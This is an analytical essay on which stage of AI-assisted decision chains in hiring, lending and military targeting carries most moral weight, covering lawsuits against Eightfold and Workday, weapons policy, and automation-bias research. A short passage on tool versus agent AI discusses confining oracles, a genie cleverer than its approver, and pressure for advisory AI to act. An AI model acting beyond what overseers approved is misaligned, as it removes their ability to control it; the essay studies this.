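# Which Delegated Tasks Matter Most in AI-Assisted Decisions

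## The stages of a decision and three senses of moral weight

In AI-assisted decision-making, people hand part of a decision to software and keep the rest. Lenders use such software to judge loan applications, employers use it to sort job applicants, and armed forces use it to pick out targets. In each field, a case (a borrower, an applicant, a building) passes through several stages, together called a decision chain, from when it is first noticed to when somebody acts on it. The stages are finding cases, putting them in order, proposing a choice and carrying it out, and an organisation can give any of them to AI. Public debate tends to focus on the end of the chain and whether a human approves what happens there. Researchers disagree about whether delegating that stage has the largest effect on the outcome, human control and accountability.

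### A hiring case

In January 2026 two Californian job seekers, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold AI, which sells hiring software to Microsoft, Morgan Stanley, Starbucks and about a hundred other employers. In their complaint, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI Inc*, they allege that the software gathers information about each applicant from the application, the employer and outside sources such as LinkedIn and GitHub, then scores the applicant from 0 to 5 for "likelihood of success" in the job. They say employers typically read only the highly ranked applications and often discard the rest unread, so the recruiter picks from what remains. They also cite Eightfold's marketing, which promises recruiters time for "final decisions". These are still allegations, and Eightfold disputes them, as Kulp reported in *Job seekers are suing an AI hiring tool* (2026).

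If the allegations are accurate, who decided that an applicant with a score of 1 would not get the job? The recruiter made the final choice but never considered that applicant. The software produced the score but did not formally reject anyone. Someone at the employer settled, by policy or habit, how far down the list anyone would read.

Kistler and Bhaumik can win without answering this question, because they rely mainly on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 US law that covers reports used even "in part" as a factor in hiring. They argue that Eightfold sells such reports without letting applicants see or correct them. The question is harder to avoid in *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit that began in 2023. Job applicants accuse Workday, another maker of hiring software, of discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. Workday denies it and maintains that its tools do not make hiring decisions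 "in California or anywhere else", according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). In a November 2026 court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), its lawyers described the company as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge".

The court had by then taken a different view and let the case proceed. It accepted that Workday could count as the employers' "agent" because they had plausibly delegated to it their traditional work of rejecting and advancing candidates, according to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026). The ruling established only that the claim was plausible enough to continue. Still, the company and the court could both be describing the facts correctly, since recruiters may make every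 hire while software makes most of the rejections. They disagree partly about which part of the work to call a "decision", so it helps to name the parts separately.

### Five stages

**Set-up** covers the choices people make before any case arrives: the goal, the data, the thresholds, the time a reviewer will have, and the target variable. The target variable is what the software tries to predict. For example, Eightfold's "likelihood of success" score means nothing until someone defines success in a job. Staying for three years is a different target from earning a good appraisal after one year.

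**Search** means finding cases and deciding which of them enter the chain. Fetch, one of the Workday features at issue in *Mobley*, does this when it brings past applicants to a recruiter's attention. No one rejects the people a search misses, because they never enter the chain.

**Ranking** means scoring or ordering the cases found, often with a cut-off below which nobody looks. The cut-off may be an explicit rule, such as "interview everyone above 4", or just the point where a busy recruiter stops scrolling. Two other Workday features belong to this stage. Candidate Skills Match compares a résumé with a job posting, and Spotlight measures how well an application fits the opening.

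**Recommendation** means proposing a particular choice to the person who decides, such as inviting an applicant or declining a loan. That person, called the reviewer, may accept, change or reject the proposal. Changing or rejecting it is called an override. A ranked list, unlike a recommendation, leaves several options open, although the top name on it works much like a recommendation.

**Execution** means carrying out the choice, with or without final human approval. For example, the employer sends the offer, the bank pays out the loan, or the aircraft releases the bomb. A decision-support system is software that filters, predicts or recommends but leaves the decision to a person. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention.

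Not every case goes through all the stages. Employers can set some screening software to automatically reject applicants who give the wrong answer to a "knockout" question, such as whether they hold a required licence. Such a rejection requires only a rule that somebody wrote during set-up, with no ranking, recommendation or reviewer. An employer can therefore truthfully say that a person approves every hire even if most rejections happen without human approval.

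### The four functions of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens

Automation researchers were dividing up this kind of work long before such hiring software existed. In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up an early and influential scale with ten levels. At the lowest level, the computer gives no help. At progressively higher levels, it narrows the options to a few, suggests one, carries out its suggestion if a person approves, and gives the person a limited time to veto. At the highest level, it acts and ignores the person altogether. The trouble with a single scale is that it gives one number to a system that may automate some tasks and leave others to people.

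In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed splitting the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action, and implementing the action. Each function can have its own degree of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. At a bank, for example, software might fetch an applicant's credit history and compute a score, an employee might decide whether to lend, and the payment system might then transfer the money. Automation there is low for selection and high for the other three functions. The phrase "human in the loop", which usually means that a person must approve something, describes only one of the four settings.

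The five stages follow the same order as the four functions, with a few differences. Ranking is a form of analysis, and execution is implementation. Search overlaps with acquiring information but is narrower in scope and more consequential. Fetching the credit history of someone who has already applied is acquisition, whereas deciding who is invited to apply is search. In the 2000 scheme, selecting an action covers both the proposal and the decision. Recommendation covers only the proposal, because much of the dispute over these systems concerns what a person does after receiving one. Set-up corresponds to none of the four functions, because they describe a system working on information after its goals and thresholds have been set.

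### Three chains side by side

US military planners divide an attack into six steps: finding a possible target in surveillance or intelligence data, fixing its location, tracking it until someone decides whether to strike, "targeting" it (judging its value and matching it with an available weapon), engaging it, and assessing the effects. They call the sequence a kill chain because a break at any step can stop all of it. Decisions about loans and jobs have no official list of steps, but their usual steps are familiar enough to compare with the military ones.

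| Stage | Targeting cycle | Loan application | Hiring funnel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-up | Commanders set objectives and rules for the use of force | The lender sets its credit policy and score cut-offs | The employer writes the job requirements and configures the software |
| Search | **Find, fix, track:** analysts and software detect a possible target, locate it and follow it | The lender advertises or sends offers; people apply | The employer advertises; people apply; software brings up past applicants |
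| Ranking | **Target:** staff or software order the targets by value and urgency | Software scores the risk of default | Software scores or sorts the applicants |
| Recommendation | **Target:** staff or software propose a target and a weapon | Software proposes approval, refusal or a closer look | Software or a recruiter proposes a shortlist |
| Execution | **Engage:** a crew or a weapon carries out the attack | The lender pays out or sends a refusal | The employer makes an offer or sends rejections |
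| Afterwards | **Assess:** analysts examine the effects | The lender watches repayments | Managers see how the new employee does |
| Where a person usually enters | An analyst checks the intelligence; a commander approves the attack | An underwriter (a lender's judge of credit risk) takes the unclear cases | A recruiter opens the ranked list; a hiring manager interviews |

The stages don't match exactly across the three fields. Fixing and tracking have no real counterpart in lending, since the applicant has supplied an address, and a single military step covers both ranking and recommendation. The last row matters more. It shows that people make the set-up choices in all three fields but come back into the chain at different points. The recruiter comes back in after the ranking. The underwriter may see only the middle band of cases, because clear approvals and clear refusals can go through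 without review. In targeting, a person typically enters at least twice. This may be the strongest safeguard of the three, but that depends largely on what the second person can check that the first did not.

### Influence, control and accountability

To call one of these stages the weightiest, morally speaking, can mean three different things.

Influence is how much the outcome would differ if people or machines did a stage differently. Bot Mutiny reported that Workday's lawyers point out that the plaintiffs describe the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. This is an argument about influence, because if switching on the software changed nothing, it would have no influence, whoever formally decided. But the comparison is weak evidence that the software changed nothing. Most job applications end in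 rejection or silence anyway, so a real difference in the odds could easily fail to show up in a collection of individual stories. A better test would compare how often similar applicants succeed with and without the software, and researchers have ways of measuring such differences.

Control is a person's practical ability to understand, change or stop what happens, which includes more than the formal right to say no. Zheng, Pan and Lan (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science*, treat human approval as substantive only when the person can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and override the recommendation in practice or pass it to someone higher up. Without those powers, they warn, the checkpoint may become "ceremonial". They also distinguish formal authority from influence, because whoever controls which alternatives reach the decision-maker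 can shape the decision without any right to approve it. They propose their conditions for substantive approval as good design for scientific research, but nothing in those conditions is specific to science. For example, a recruiter who cannot see the applicants below the cut-off cannot inspect the relevant evidence.

Accountability means having to explain the outcome and bear its consequences. It usually follows a person's office and can diverge from the other two senses. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) distinguish role responsibility, the duties for which an operator is answerable, from causal responsibility, the operator's actual contribution to what happened. They give three reasons why the two can differ. The operator may lack the authority that the role requires, or may have it but find the automation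 too opaque to supervise. The operator may also be able to override anything and yet, given how the machine and the environment behave, barely change the probabilities of the outcomes. In all three cases, the law may still hold the operator fully responsible.

Douer and Meyer applied their model to weapon systems and found that the human share of causal responsibility was often low, even where the human had major functions to perform. A person can therefore be assigned a large task and still have little effect on the result. The calculation uses simplified systems and assumes that conditions stay stable and that the analyst knows how well both human and machine perform, so it does not establish how often real operators are in that position.

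The three senses apply to three different people in *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional interactive story by Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm in war. An army's software scores every resident of a town from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to belong to the enemy force, and classes anyone who scores seven or above as a member. A man named Christo scores seven. An analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, which includes a machine translation from a dialect the analyst cannot read, and the duty translator is away. The analyst skips part of the file and confirms the rating, and the report goes to command.

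Suppose that a commander then orders a strike and that Christo turns out to be a civilian. Whoever set the threshold at seven had much of the influence, because at eight the software would not have classed Christo as an enemy and the report might never have reached command. The analyst could still have refused to confirm the rating, but had little control with only three minutes to decide. The commander is accountable for giving the order. Airwars wrote the story to show the dangers of such systems, and it is not evidence of how often they occur. But roles can be divided this way without anyone breaking a rule, which is partly why it is hard to say who should answer for the death.

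### Two kinds of error

A false positive is a case that passes along the chain when it should have stopped, and a false negative is a case that stops when it should have gone on. In targeting, a civilian building that a commander approves for attack is a false positive, and a rocket launcher that software or an analyst dismisses as a lorry is a false negative. A lender makes a false positive by granting a loan to someone who cannot repay it, and a false negative by refusing someone who would have repaid. In hiring they are the recruit who cannot do the job and the good applicant whom no recruiter ever sees. (Builders of credit models often use the labels the other way round, because a default is the "positive" result their models look for. Defining the terms by movement along the chain keeps them the same in all three fields.)

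False positives and false negatives differ in whom they harm and who discovers them. A bad loan costs the lender money and appears in its accounts within months or years. A wrongful refusal harms only the applicant, and the lender has no repayment record that would reveal the mistake. Hiring is much the same. In targeting, it is the false positive that kills people outside the organisation, and it may also stay hidden, since those who assess whether a bomb destroyed its target need not check whether the target was the right one. A reviewer late in the chain can in principle stop a false positive, but cannot correct a false negative from an earlier stage because that case never reaches them.

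### Four rival answers

People disagree about which delegated stage matters most. Some choose execution, because a choice then becomes an act that may be impossible to undo, and when a machine acts alone, nobody is in a position to stop it. Others choose recommendation, because a reviewer who receives a machine's proposal may accept it without enough independent checking, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. A third group chooses search and ranking, because these stages determine which cases a reviewer sees. A fourth chooses set-up, because a single choice of goal, data or threshold affects every later case.

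## The case that execution matters most

People who put execution first argue that it is the step that causes harm. People die when a crew or a weapon fires, not when a database holds a wrong score or a commander's screen shows a wrong recommendation. Anyone who notices the mistake can correct it, usually easily, but only before the weapon fires. A further premise, from legal philosophy, is that when a person freely decides to act on advice, the resulting harm is that person's doing and not the adviser's.

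### Where harm happens and whether anyone can undo it

The argument applies mainly to the use of force, because its premises about harm fit air strikes well but loans and jobs less well. An applicant can miss out on a job because no recruiter opened their file, in which case there is no moment of execution to guard. A lender can reverse a mistaken refusal the next day, although the applicant may have lost the house by then.

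Even in targeting, the last check does not have the most influence merely because it comes last. Suppose an analyst and then a commander each reject half of the civilian buildings that reach them as proposed targets, so that a quarter get through. If a machine that rejects none replaces either person, the share rises to half. The last check does, however, have more recent information than the earlier ones. An analyst who approves a building as a target on Monday cannot know that a family will move in on Tuesday. The final check therefore has special influence when circumstances change quickly, but not when the error was already in the file.

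### A free act between advice and harm

The premise about responsibility comes from H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré's *Causation in the Law* (1959), which examines how lawyers and ordinary speakers trace harm to its cause. In one example, a man throws a lighted cigarette into bracken, which catches fire. If a normal breeze spreads the flames and the forest burns down, he caused the forest fire. But if the flames are about to die out when a second man, acting on his own, deliberately pours petrol on them, the second man caused the forest fire, even though there would have been no flames without the first. Lawyers call such an act a *novus actus interveniens*, or new intervening act.

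On this view, when software proposes a target and an officer orders the strike, the killing is the officer's act. If a weapon selects its own target and fires, no person's decision comes between the software's error and the death. Human approval would therefore determine whose act the killing was, as well as adding a safety check.

For Hart and Honoré, though, the later act breaks the causal link only if it is "free, deliberate and informed". A nurse who injects poison from a bottle that someone has labelled as medicine does not break it, because she does not know it is poison. An officer who approves a strike on a home because the software has marked it as a weapons store is closer to the nurse than to the man with the petrol. The officer may still be negligent for failing to check, but responsibility no longer passes cleanly to the officer. The premise works best for an officer who knows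 exactly what the target is and strikes anyway, which is not the case that most worries critics of these systems.

It also doesn't remove the first man's influence. Without the cigarette there would have been no forest fire, so he made a difference to the outcome whether or not anyone blames him.

### The line in weapons policy

Weapons policy has nevertheless mostly restricted delegation at the point of execution. Directive 3000.09, which the US Department of Defense reissued in January 2023, defines autonomous weapon systems by their ability to "select and engage" targets unaided. The department permits such weapons but requires senior officials to approve most of them before development and again before deployment. It also requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A semi-autonomous weapon, which engages only targets that an operator has selected,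 normally does not need the senior officials' approval.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and the UN expert group on autonomous weapons use nearly the same definition. The UN group's June 2026 draft covers systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target". *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) traces more than a decade of debate in Geneva over whether selecting a target includes identifying it, and whether a system must do everything on the list or only some of it. But no text put to the group made engagement optional. Software could therefore find, rank and recommend every target in a war without meeting the definition, as long as people ordered the attacks.

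Sari also gives a legal reason why execution matters. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. Sari argues that this duty applies to the particular person or object under attack, so nobody can fully meet it while knowing only the target's category. For example, the Harpy, an Israeli munition, flies over an area searching for radar emissions, compares them with a library of hostile signatures and attacks a match without further confirmation. Whoever launches it has approved a class of radars without checking the particular one it will hit.

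This argument is stronger than the one from intervening acts because it still works when the operator is honestly mistaken. Some judgements can only be made about a particular target, and with such a weapon that target appears only at the end. But Sari asks how operators and machines could divide the parts of the check, rather than concluding that a person must confirm every attack.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) adds a moral argument that does not depend on error rates. The Standard's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* reports that in August 2026 the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, warned that the world was close to crossing a "moral red line", the autonomous targeting of humans by machines. They want a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects the operator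 cannot predict. An ICRC expert quoted in JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) said that weapons which target people reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations".

If that is right, it would be wrong for a machine to kill people even if it killed only lawful targets. But the objection seems to apply to more than execution. A man who dies because an officer spent ten seconds approving the score a system gave him has also been reduced to data. The ICRC seems to recognise this. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) reports the ICRC's warning that decision-support systems may undermine the judgement the law requires, and its argument that some of them need legal review, as weapons do.

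Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, drew a similar line in February 2026 when it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough, but left open whether such weapons might be needed later. The company also refused to support mass surveillance of Americans, which is closer to search than to execution, so it evidently did not think only execution mattered.

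The Pentagon responded by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case in October, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November. Although the dispute was partly about who fires weapons, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

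The newest international agreement keeps to the narrower view. On 21 November 2026 the 128 members of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons asked the expert group to draft an international instrument on autonomous weapons during 2027 and 2028. They put off deciding whether it will be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed a binding treaty, and campaigners counted 98 states that supported one or were open to negotiating it. But the members decide by consensus, and the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia maintained that existing law already covers these weapons. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant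 achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half empty.

The talks leave out most decision-support systems. Blanchard and Bruun found in 2025 that no international forum was dedicated to regulating them.

### Direct and indirect paths to harm

Blanchard and Bruun of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) write that an autonomous weapon creates a direct path from misidentification to harm, because the machine itself executes the attack. If it classes a civilian as a combatant, it attacks unless something stops it. With a decision-support system the path is indirect, because a person must believe the output and act on it.

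The safeguards differ accordingly. People can limit an autonomous weapon's types of target, area and operating time in advance, or keep a means of shutting it down. Safeguarding a decision-support system depends mainly on whether its users can challenge, correct or disregard its output.

An indirect path should be safer in each case if the person on it sometimes says no, but it may also lead to more cases. Blanchard and Bruun point out that decision-support systems operate across more of the targeting cycle than autonomous weapons do, and that faster decisions can mean more attacks in a short time. Suppose a staff working without software approves ten targets a day, one of them wrongly, and with software approves a hundred, five of them wrongly. The error rate has halved, but there are five times as many wrongful approvals.

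A single system can also move between the two classes. The US Patriot air-defence system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a target that the system has detected and selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages the target itself. Changing the mode moves the same radar, software and missiles from one class to the other. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that the class can depend on how people configure and command a system as well as on how engineers built it.

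Defenders of the execution view can accept this and even use it. If everything upstream stays the same, comparing the two modes isolates what the last human step contributes. Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes two incidents from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that allow a small version of this comparison. In March, a Patriot crew authorised a launch that killed two British airmen after the system classed their Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile. In April, a Patriot battery in auto-fire mode killed a US Navy pilot after the system mistook the pilot's aircraft for a ballistic missile. Only the March launch needed a person's approval, and that step did not stop the error.

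Two accidents are weak evidence of how much approval helps in general, because they leave out every false alarm in which a crew declined to fire. Still, a British inquiry found that the crew in the Tornado case had only about a minute to decide, so even an indirect path can be very short.

### Tools and oracles

Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, have had a similar debate about machines far more capable than a Patriot battery. In a 2012 essay, Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that developers could build "tools" instead of "agents". Both would calculate which action best served a given goal. An agent would then carry out that action, while a tool would describe it to the user, along with its likely consequences and other high-scoring actions. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which plans a route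 but does not drive the car.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom compared an "oracle", which only answers questions, with a "genie", which carries out a command and waits for the next one. He thought an oracle would be easier to confine, and that its operators could put the same question to several oracles and compare the answers. A genie could also offer some protection if it previewed the outcome and waited for human approval before executing the command, although it may be cleverer than the person approving.

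Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute that Karnofsky's essay criticised, replied that Google Maps was a misleading model. A driver can easily judge a route, but a more ambitious plan may have countless consequences, and the software must decide which of them to mention. To choose well, it must already understand well what its user would mind. A simpler version of the reply, which also applies to ordinary software, is that choosing which plan to show is already power. If a program considers a thousand plans and displays three, its user can choose freely among those three but cannot pick any of the other 997.

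A user who can recognise a harmful plan and refuse it never has to end up worse off than if they had done nothing. An agent that acts alone offers no such guarantee, which seems to me the best argument for tools over agents. But the user may still accept an inferior plan because the tool never showed them the better ones. And the guarantee fails if the user cannot recognise the harmful plan, or if doing nothing is itself dangerous. For example, a Patriot crew that refuses to fire too many times will eventually let a real missile through.

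AI tools that only advise may also come to act. Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that competition favours systems that act, because waiting for a person is slow and a system that acts can gather better information. This makes tool AI a less dependable safeguard. The difference between advising and acting remains as large, but people will probably face steady pressure to let advisory systems act.

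### When approval is a formality

The main objection to the execution view is that a person can approve a machine's choice without really deciding anything. In *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, Villar separates human control, which includes the ability to intervene in time, from human judgement about whether a particular attack is lawful. An approval button can give a person that control without ensuring that they judge whether the attack is lawful.

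Villar's example is a civilian who joins in the fighting. Under the laws of war, such a person loses protection from attack only while taking part. Whether someone is taking part depends on what they are doing and in what circumstances, which a profile compiled from phone signals and satellite images may not show. An officer who receives only the finished profile can accept or reject it, but has little basis for either. In Villar's view, the officer's presence then mainly makes the system look legitimate.

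Blanchard and Bruun reach a similar conclusion more cautiously. They warn that if speed combines with automation bias, the operator may passively approve whatever the system recommends, which turns the system into an autonomous weapon in practice.

Villar's argument is conceptual and includes no figures on what operators see or how often they refuse. It probably goes too far in treating machine-made profiles as preventing judgement, since an officer may also have live video, reports from troops nearby or time to ask for more. Villar accepts that software which only gathers and presents information can leave the officer able to judge. So it matters more how much of the underlying evidence the officer sees than whether the machine has drawn a conclusion from it.

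NATO's targeting procedure shows how a final check can miss the important error. As Sari describes it, staff develop a target, review whether it is lawful, and add it to a list if it is approved. Before attacking, the crew must positively identify the target, by sight or with sensors. This confirms that the object is the one on the list but not that it belonged there, so a crew could perform the check perfectly and still destroy a building that someone had listed by mistake.

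Defenders of the execution view reply that the remedy for empty approval is better approval. If judges sign search warrants without reading them, the sensible response is to make them read the warrants, not to treat warrants as unimportant. Reviewers should have the powers that Zheng and colleagues required for substantive approval, enough time to use them, and no reason to fear for their careers if they refuse. This is compatible with the position of Villar, who does not call for a ban and wants people to make the relevant decisions themselves. The objection may even support the execution view, since empty approval is troubling largely because it lets a machine make the final decision while the paperwork still names a person.

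But better approval takes time, and the reviewer rarely controls how much there is. If software proposes a hundred targets a day and each gets three minutes, one officer can finish in five hours. At half an hour each, the list takes fifty hours and needs at least seven officers on eight-hour shifts, which may cancel much of the speed the armed force wanted from the software. An officer can insist on more time for one doubtful case, but probably not for all hundred, so whoever sets the staffing and the time limit has largely decided how thorough the approval will be before the first target appears.

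## The case that recommendation matters most

People who put recommendation first think the power to refuse a proposal means little in practice, as when an officer has three minutes to review each target. A reviewer who lacks the time, information or incentive to disagree will usually accept the proposal, so whoever made it has in effect decided. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, warns that the human at the end of such a process may be "ornamental". Economists developed the underlying argument before this software existed, to describe human bosses and their subordinates.

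### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In the paper's model, a principal has the right to choose a project and an agent suggests one. Neither knows at first what the projects are worth. The principal finds out with probability E and the agent with probability e, and some projects are so bad that neither would choose a project at random.

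If the principal is informed about the projects, she chooses the one she prefers, whatever the agent suggests. If only the agent is informed, he suggests his own favourite and she approves it, because she would probably do worse by choosing for herself. If neither is informed, no project goes ahead. The agent's proposal therefore prevails with probability (1 − E)e, where E is the probability that the principal is informed and e is the probability that the agent is.

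Suppose the agent is well informed in 90% of cases (e = 0.9) and the principal in half of them (E = 0.5). The agent then has real authority in 0.5 × 0.9 = 45% of cases. If the principal's workload grows until she is well informed in only a fifth of cases, the agent's share rises to 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%, even though her formal authority hasn't changed. She makes the choice in 20% of cases, and in the other 8% nothing happens.

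Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the factors that shift real authority to subordinates. One of their examples is an outside examiner who first gets involved when the thesis is finished and by then usually has to accept it.

Software fits the agent's role imperfectly, because the agent in the model admits when he knows nothing, while many scoring systems produce a number for every case. More importantly, it is rational for the principal to approve projects without checking them only because a project the agent likes is never worse for her than doing nothing. That is roughly true of a list of people to interview, but not of an air strike. If a wrongful strike is twenty times as bad as a correct one is good, an officer who cannot check should refuse unless more than 20 in 21 recommendations (about 95%) are right. If officers approve less reliable recommendations without checking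 them, the model does not explain why. The reason must be psychological or lie in what happens to people who refuse.

### Why reviewers accept

Automation bias leads people to overlook problems that a system fails to flag and to act on its wrong advice, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains. The second mistake is the relevant one for recommendation. *A Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence and Automation Bias in Radiology* (2026), a meta-analysis of five studies, found that wrong advice multiplied the odds of a misreading by about five (pooled odds ratio for following wrong advice 4.89, 95% confidence interval 2.14 to 11.18).

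The most striking figures come from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. These gaps overstate the harm from wrong advice because they also include the benefit of right advice.

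Anchoring affects reviewers who think about the case but start from the number on the screen. People typically move only about 30% of the way towards advice, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment that found both automation bias and anchoring. At that rate, a loan officer who would have lent $20,000 but sees a recommendation of $60,000 lends $32,000. The bank's records would show an override, although the software raised the loan by $12,000. Counting overrides can therefore understate how much a recommendation influenced the result.

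A default is what happens if the reviewer does nothing. Software can have a similar effect by making acceptance easier than rejection, for example by asking for written reasons only when a reviewer disagrees. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,784 people who checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Half of them had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one. This group rejected fewer figures and missed more errors than the other half, but it also rejected fewer correct figures, so its overall accuracy was no lower.

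The effect was small, and a bonus for the most accurate participants made no clear difference. The type of error mattered far more. Participants caught 82% of errors such as confused digits, but only 31% of those that required an understanding of the accounting rules to spot. Extra effort or motivation may not help a reviewer much if they lack the knowledge to recognise the mistake.

Blame can make agreement a sensible choice even for someone who suspects that the machine is wrong. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people judged lawsuits against radiologists. In one case, the radiologist had missed a brain bleed. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when nobody mentioned AI, and half did when the AI had missed the bleed too. When the AI had found it, nearly three-quarters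 sided with the patient for the same mistake. In a later experiment, reported in Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, the share of jurors who found fault fell from 75% to 53% if the radiologist had read the scan twice. A visible second reading would protect the radiologist, but it would use up time the software was meant to save.

### A recommendation without new information

Most experiments give people a prediction and a recommendation together, so either could cause the effect. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a case where the recommendation was added later. Judges in Kentucky could already see a score for each defendant's risk of being rearrested or missing court. In June 2011, the state began recommending that judges not require defendants with low or moderate scores to post money bail, a sum paid to leave jail. The method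 of calculating the scores stayed the same.

Decisions without money bail rose by about half in the low- and moderate-risk groups. The new policy also required judges to consider the scores, which some may have ignored before, so part of the rise may be due to that requirement. Albright estimated that judges had already used the scores in about 80% of cases, and attributed an increase of 30 to 40% among borderline defendants to the recommendation alone. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people with only misdemeanour charges and no risk factors, whose low risk must have been obvious without a score.

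This is the best evidence for the recommendation view, because it concerns real decisions and the recommendation gave the judges almost no new facts. Albright's explanation is that a judge who follows official advice can share the blame if a released defendant commits a crime. The data fit that explanation but do not show what the judges were thinking.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found a similar pattern elsewhere. Just before an election, judges seeking another term became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Rates of pretrial misconduct hardly changed. The judges may have been protecting themselves from blame or simply trying to look tough.

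### When people follow advice and when they refuse it

Reviewers do not accept everything an AI recommends. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians who had been wrong switched to correct advice in 64.3% of cases, and those who had been right rejected wrong advice in 64.6%. Overall, the advice led physicians to correct 110 answers and change 23 from right to wrong, so its influence was large and mostly good.

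Physicians were much less likely to keep their correct answer when they thought a cited source supported the AI's wrong one. They kept it in only 8 of 23 such cases, compared with 23 of 25 when they judged that no cited source supported the AI. The numbers are small, and some physicians may have found a source convincing because they had already accepted the AI's answer. Still, the result suggests that showing reviewers more evidence may not be enough to protect them from wrong recommendations, and training may not be enough either. *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, summarises a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received ChatGPT suggestions with planted errors still reasoned worse than those who received suggestions without them.

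The opposite failure is algorithm aversion, the rejection of a machine's advice even when it is good. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians first disagreed with the AI in 499 assessments, then accepted its diagnosis in 79.2% of them. Their final diagnosis was right in 95.9% of the cases where they accepted it and only 31.7% of those where they did not. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper et al., 2025) found that the accuracy of 223 dermatologists rose only from 63% to 65% with AI advice. By contrast, participants in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, who were mostly nurses, accepted half of the incorrect recommendations. The dermatologists were specialists classifying images in their own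 field, while the nurses judged short primary-care cases.

Experience seems to protect people from bad advice, but it also seems to make them reject some good advice. The ear specialists with professorships accepted the AI's diagnosis less often than senior residents did (65.8% against 84.0%), but when they rejected it they were right only 42.3% of the time. Time limits, by contrast, increased reliance in *Stuck on Suggestions*, and *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) cites research by Snyder and colleagues that found people rely on an algorithm more both when they must decide quickly and when it outperforms them on average. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, reports that visible mistakes can destroy trust even when the system performs as well as anyone should expect.

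Even the wording of a warning can affect how many errors people make. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants sorted images of cells with help from an AI that was wrong on one type of image. Those told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time made errors on 13% of these images. The error rate was 20% among those told that it was right 80% of the time and 29% among those told nothing.

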